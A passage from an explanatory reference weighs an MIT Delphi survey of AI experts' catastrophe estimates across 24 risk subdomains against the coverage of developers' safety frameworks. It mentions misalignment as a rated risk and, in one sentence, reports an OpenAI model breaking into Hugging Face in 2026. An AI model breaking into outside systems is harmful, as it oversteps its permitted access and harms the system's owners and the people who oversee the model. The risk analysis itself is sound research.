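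Asking developers to explain why they left risks out is the best of the three options, because it lets a framework stay narrow and would show whether the developer had considered each risk. The main drawback is that someone has to judge the reasons. A company could write 21 plausible paragraphs to justify doing nothing, and a scorer who gave credit for every explanation would again be rewarding companies for merely mentioning risks.

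## Could the omitted risks be catastrophic as well?

Many AI experts think so. The MIT team asked 272 of them how much harm each of the 24 subdomains could cause by 2030. On average, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of the 24 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The 18 include power centralisation (6.1), competitive dynamics (6.4) and false or misleading information (3.1), which frameworks rarely or never address.

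However, the study's threshold for catastrophe is lower than the word suggests. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in worldwide losses over five years would meet it. The results are a good reason to ask developers about power and competition, but much weaker evidence that a framework should cover all 24 subdomains.

### How the study worked

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, which asked experts the same questions in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of the earlier ratings along with anonymous comments, and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

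To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk and governance. The team invited 826 people from its own database or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them took part. The others nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks. The experts worked in 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine worked at a frontier AI company.

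Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each subdomain they knew about. The scale describes ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
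| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The top level originally started at $10 billion, but the team raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Thompson's slides close the gap by extending "severe" to $100 billion, but the paper does not.

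Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately didn't say what those efforts would be, so one expert may have pictured new laws while another pictured better software filters.

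Companies' frameworks were already an existing practice in 2025, so the business-as-usual estimates should allow for them.

### What the experts expected

The paper prints figures for nine subdomains and plots the rest in a chart. The ranges in the table follow from the paper's overall totals. The last column repeats this reference's count of nine current frameworks.

| Subdomain | Severity rank | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigation | Frameworks that address it |
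|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Joint 1st | 21.5% | 12% | 8 |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Joint 1st | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Joint 1st | 16.6% | 7% | 1 |
| 6.1 Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 4th | 18.0% | 11% | 1 |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 5th | 12.8% | 5–10% | 0 |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | Below 5th | About 17% | 9% | 6 |
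| 6.5 Governance failure | Below 5th | About 14% | 5–10% | 1 |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | Below 5th | Over 10% | 12% | 0 |
| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Below 5th | Over 10% | 11% | 0 |
| The other 15 | 6th to 24th | At least 10% for nine, lower for six | 5–10% | 0 to 9 |

The severity rank uses the whole range of outcomes, so a risk can rank high without a high chance of catastrophe. To get the score, the team multiplied each severity level by its probability and added up the results. For example, one expert on discrimination gave 70% to "substantial" harm and 30% to "severe" harm. That gives (0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 4) = 3.3 out of 5, close to the top score of 3.49, even though the expert gave catastrophe no chance.

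False information ranks above misalignment (7.1), even though its chance of catastrophe is lower, because the experts expected it to do serious damage more reliably and expected a wider spread of outcomes from misalignment.

The two subdomains that experts rate most likely to cause a catastrophe, 7.2 and 4.2, are also among those that developers' frameworks address most often. Misalignment, power centralisation and competition rank just below them, with similar chances of catastrophe, but six frameworks address misalignment and only Anthropic's addresses the other two.

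Five subdomains stay above 10% even with mitigation. Frameworks rarely or never cover three of them: power centralisation, inequality and environmental harm.

Some omissions look more reasonable. Overreliance (5.1) ranked 20th for severity. AI welfare (7.5) also got low ratings, although the team warns against reading much into them because the scale had no category for harm to AI systems.

### How high is the bar for catastrophe?

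The study's threshold for deaths is far stricter than OpenAI's, but its threshold for financial loss is looser. The fourth column below divides the lowest qualifying loss by the lowest qualifying number of deaths, which gives the loss equivalent to one death under each definition. The OpenAI figure is based on assumed minimums of 2,000 deaths and $200 billion.

| Definition | Deaths | Financial damage | Dollars per death | Must it be one event? |
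|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic" in the Delphi study | Over 1 million | $100 billion or more | $100,000 | No, harm adds up over five years |
| "Severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million | No, but it must be immediate or irreversible |
| "Catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53 | Over 50, including serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property damage | About $20 million | Yes |

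The Delphi study gives financial loss about 1,000 times as much weight, relative to deaths, as OpenAI's framework does. A disaster that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition but reach only level 4 on the experts' scale. A worldwide loss of $120 billion would be catastrophic on the experts' scale but would probably fall short of OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions".

Spread over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, or about 0.02% of world economic output. Several experts did this division themselves and judged that current harms already reach the top level. One wrote that AI-assisted scams exceed $20 billion a year, and another said the same of cyberattacks that involve AI.

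An expert on inequality objected that the question was "severely flawed". The expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing.

The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks includes catastrophes in which no one dies. The study didn't ask experts which kind of harm they had in mind, so we can't tell how much of that figure refers to mass death. But Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported it as a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions".

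### One event or many?

If criminals used AI to steal $5,000 each from five million people a year, the victims would lose $25 billion a year, or $125 billion over five years. That is a catastrophe on the experts' scale. It would not count under SB 53, because each theft is a separate incident. It would probably not meet OpenAI's test either, because the total is a little low and banks and governments could respond after the first thefts.

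Adding up harm over five years brings in almost anything that affects many people a little, which helps to explain how so many subdomains reached 10%. A rule that counts only single events keeps the list of dangers short.

The experts' scale also had no equivalent of OpenAI's "net new" criterion. One expert asked whether to count all harm connected with AI or only harm that wouldn't have happened without it. Fraud, pollution and propaganda all existed before AI, so the answer could change the ratings of these risks a great deal. An expert on environmental harm described it as a risk that "was already severe without AI".

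The omitted risks could still cause serious harm. The scale's top level for democracy is global collapse or permanent authoritarian rule, which would be worse than many of the events that frameworks cover. But the 18% for power centralisation also covers other outcomes. One expert who rated this subdomain was thinking about large AI companies driving start-ups out of business.

### How far to trust the percentages

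The published probabilities are averages, and a minority of very worried experts can raise an average substantially. If 80 experts out of 100 gave a risk a 2% chance of catastrophe and the other 20 gave it 60%, the average would be 13.6%, although four out of five thought catastrophe very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the extremes. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe.

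People also find small probabilities hard to express. Someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely but possible may write 5% or 10% because those numbers are convenient, even though 10% is 100 times as large as 0.1%. An expert on human agency (5.2) gave "a 10% catastrophic tail" under business as usual and 5% with mitigation. Another expert wondered how much bias affected such round numbers.

The paper states that all 24 risks stay above 5% with mitigation. One of them is AI welfare, although experts struggled to interpret that question and one was more than 99.999% sure that the risk "is nothing". If a question this confusing still produced an average above 5%, the same finding is weak evidence about the other risks near that level.

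Earlier research found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That margin would allow a probability of 2% instead of 20%. At 2%, the risk of a million deaths would still justify serious precautions, but the risk of a $100 billion loss would be a much more ordinary problem.

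The comparison between risks should be more reliable than the percentages, because a general tendency to exaggerate would raise the percentages for every risk. But different people rated different risks, and only 34 experts said they knew about environmental harm. People who specialise in a danger may also worry about it more than others do. The top five scores are within 0.05 points of each other, so their exact order means little.

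A separate question avoids part of this problem. All 272 experts saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most:

- weapons and cyberattacks (4.2): 26.8%
- power centralisation (6.1): 23.5%
- disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (4.1): 22.1%
- loss of consensus reality (3.2): 21.6%
- dangerous capabilities (7.2): 21.6%

Specialists and the whole group both rank power centralisation high, so it is the best-supported of the omitted risks. Competition and false information are not on this list. Overreliance came eighth, well above its rank for severity.

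The experts also finished answering in November 2025, before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in 2026 and before OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Both events would probably have raised the ratings for 4.2 and 7.2.

### When one disaster counts several times

Because the subdomains overlap, experts could count the same harm more than once. For example, the definition of false information (3.1) covers only falsehoods that AI spreads by accident. But one expert justified a high rating by citing the cost of scams, which belong under 4.3, and another mentioned governments that stay in power through misinformation, which is closer to 4.1. Some of the concern that put 3.1 in fifth place may therefore be about deliberate deception. A framework that only limited a model's factual errors would do little to address such deception.

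Weapons raise a similar problem. One expert cited deaths from AI-assisted drones in Ukraine as evidence of severe harm from dangerous capabilities (7.2). Nearly all the frameworks are marked as covering 7.2, but they concentrate on pathogens, hacking and AI research, so they wouldn't necessarily prevent those deaths.

Competition and governance failure overlap with almost every other risk. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, co-author Peter Slattery calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company rushed out a model that helped someone release a pathogen, an expert could count the deaths under competition, governance failure, weapons and dangerous capabilities.

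For this reason, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the probabilities into one figure. With probabilities of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − (0.785 × 0.79), or about 38%, if the two were independent. It would be about 22% if they were nearly always the same catastrophe.

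The overlap weakens the case for listing competition as one more risk in a framework, but it also means a commitment on competition could reduce several dangers at once. With mitigation, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competition fell from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. They may have thought this risk was relatively easy to reduce, although this can't be confirmed from the study.

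### Whom the experts held responsible

The experts rated the responsibility of seven groups, from general-purpose AI developers to members of the public, from 1 to 5. Each rating was meant to combine whether the group should act, whether it has the skills and resources to act, and how much it contributes to the harm.

Like general-purpose developers, "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) got a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. People affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert compared developers to social media platforms, which can do more about misinformation than the people who share it.

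An expert on employment disagreed, arguing that makers of chatbots are no more responsible for call-centre workers than makers of solar panels are for coal miners. The expert assigned that responsibility to the companies that replace their staff and to governments.

A high responsibility rating for developers doesn't mean the risk belongs in a framework. The experts gave one overall rating, so the results don't separate a duty to act from the ability to solve the problem. The team also didn't ask which measures would work. A developer could meet its responsibility through a product policy, a payment to displaced workers or support for a new law.

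### Which risks could a framework help with?

Saeri and colleagues themselves doubt that technical safeguards on models can solve structural problems such as power centralisation and inequality. They assign these problems to competition policy, labour protections and governance arrangements "rather than developer safety teams". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* draws the same conclusion but proposes using such measures alongside technical ones.

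However, a framework can contain promises about how the company behaves as well as restrictions on the model. The table lists some promises a developer could make. They are suggestions for this comparison, and the experts did not assess them.

| Subdomain | What a developer could promise | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Power centralisation | Stop any small group of staff, including executives, from secretly using its strongest models to gain power | Limit the power of the whole industry |
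| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | State when it would delay a model, whatever its rivals do | Make rivals delay theirs |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Give outside auditors access and publish their findings | Write or enforce laws |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | Test for errors in areas such as medicine, and set a limit for release | Stop people from spreading falsehoods |
| 6.2 Inequality and jobs | Publish evidence about which jobs its models can do | Retrain workers or redistribute income |
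| 6.6 Environmental harm | Publish and limit its energy use and emissions | Clean up the electricity supply |

Power centralisation is the strongest case for widening frameworks. Both specialists and the whole group rated it highly, its estimated chance of catastrophe stays above 10% even with mitigation, and the developer controls who can use its most capable internal models. Competition is the next strongest case, because each developer decides whether to release early. One expert suggested that developers could also form a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police each other.

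The study supports better testing for false information, but it is less clear that one model's accidental errors could cause a catastrophe. A company's energy use fits better in an environmental report, where many large developers already discuss it. Jobs and inequality depend mostly on decisions by employers and governments.

The study also supports strengthening what frameworks already contain. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from weapons and dangerous capabilities at about 21% with existing practices, and 12% even after further mitigation. A developer with a limited safety staff could reasonably assign them to those two subdomains first. The promises about power and competition would take little away from that work, since they depend more on the company's leaders than on new tests.
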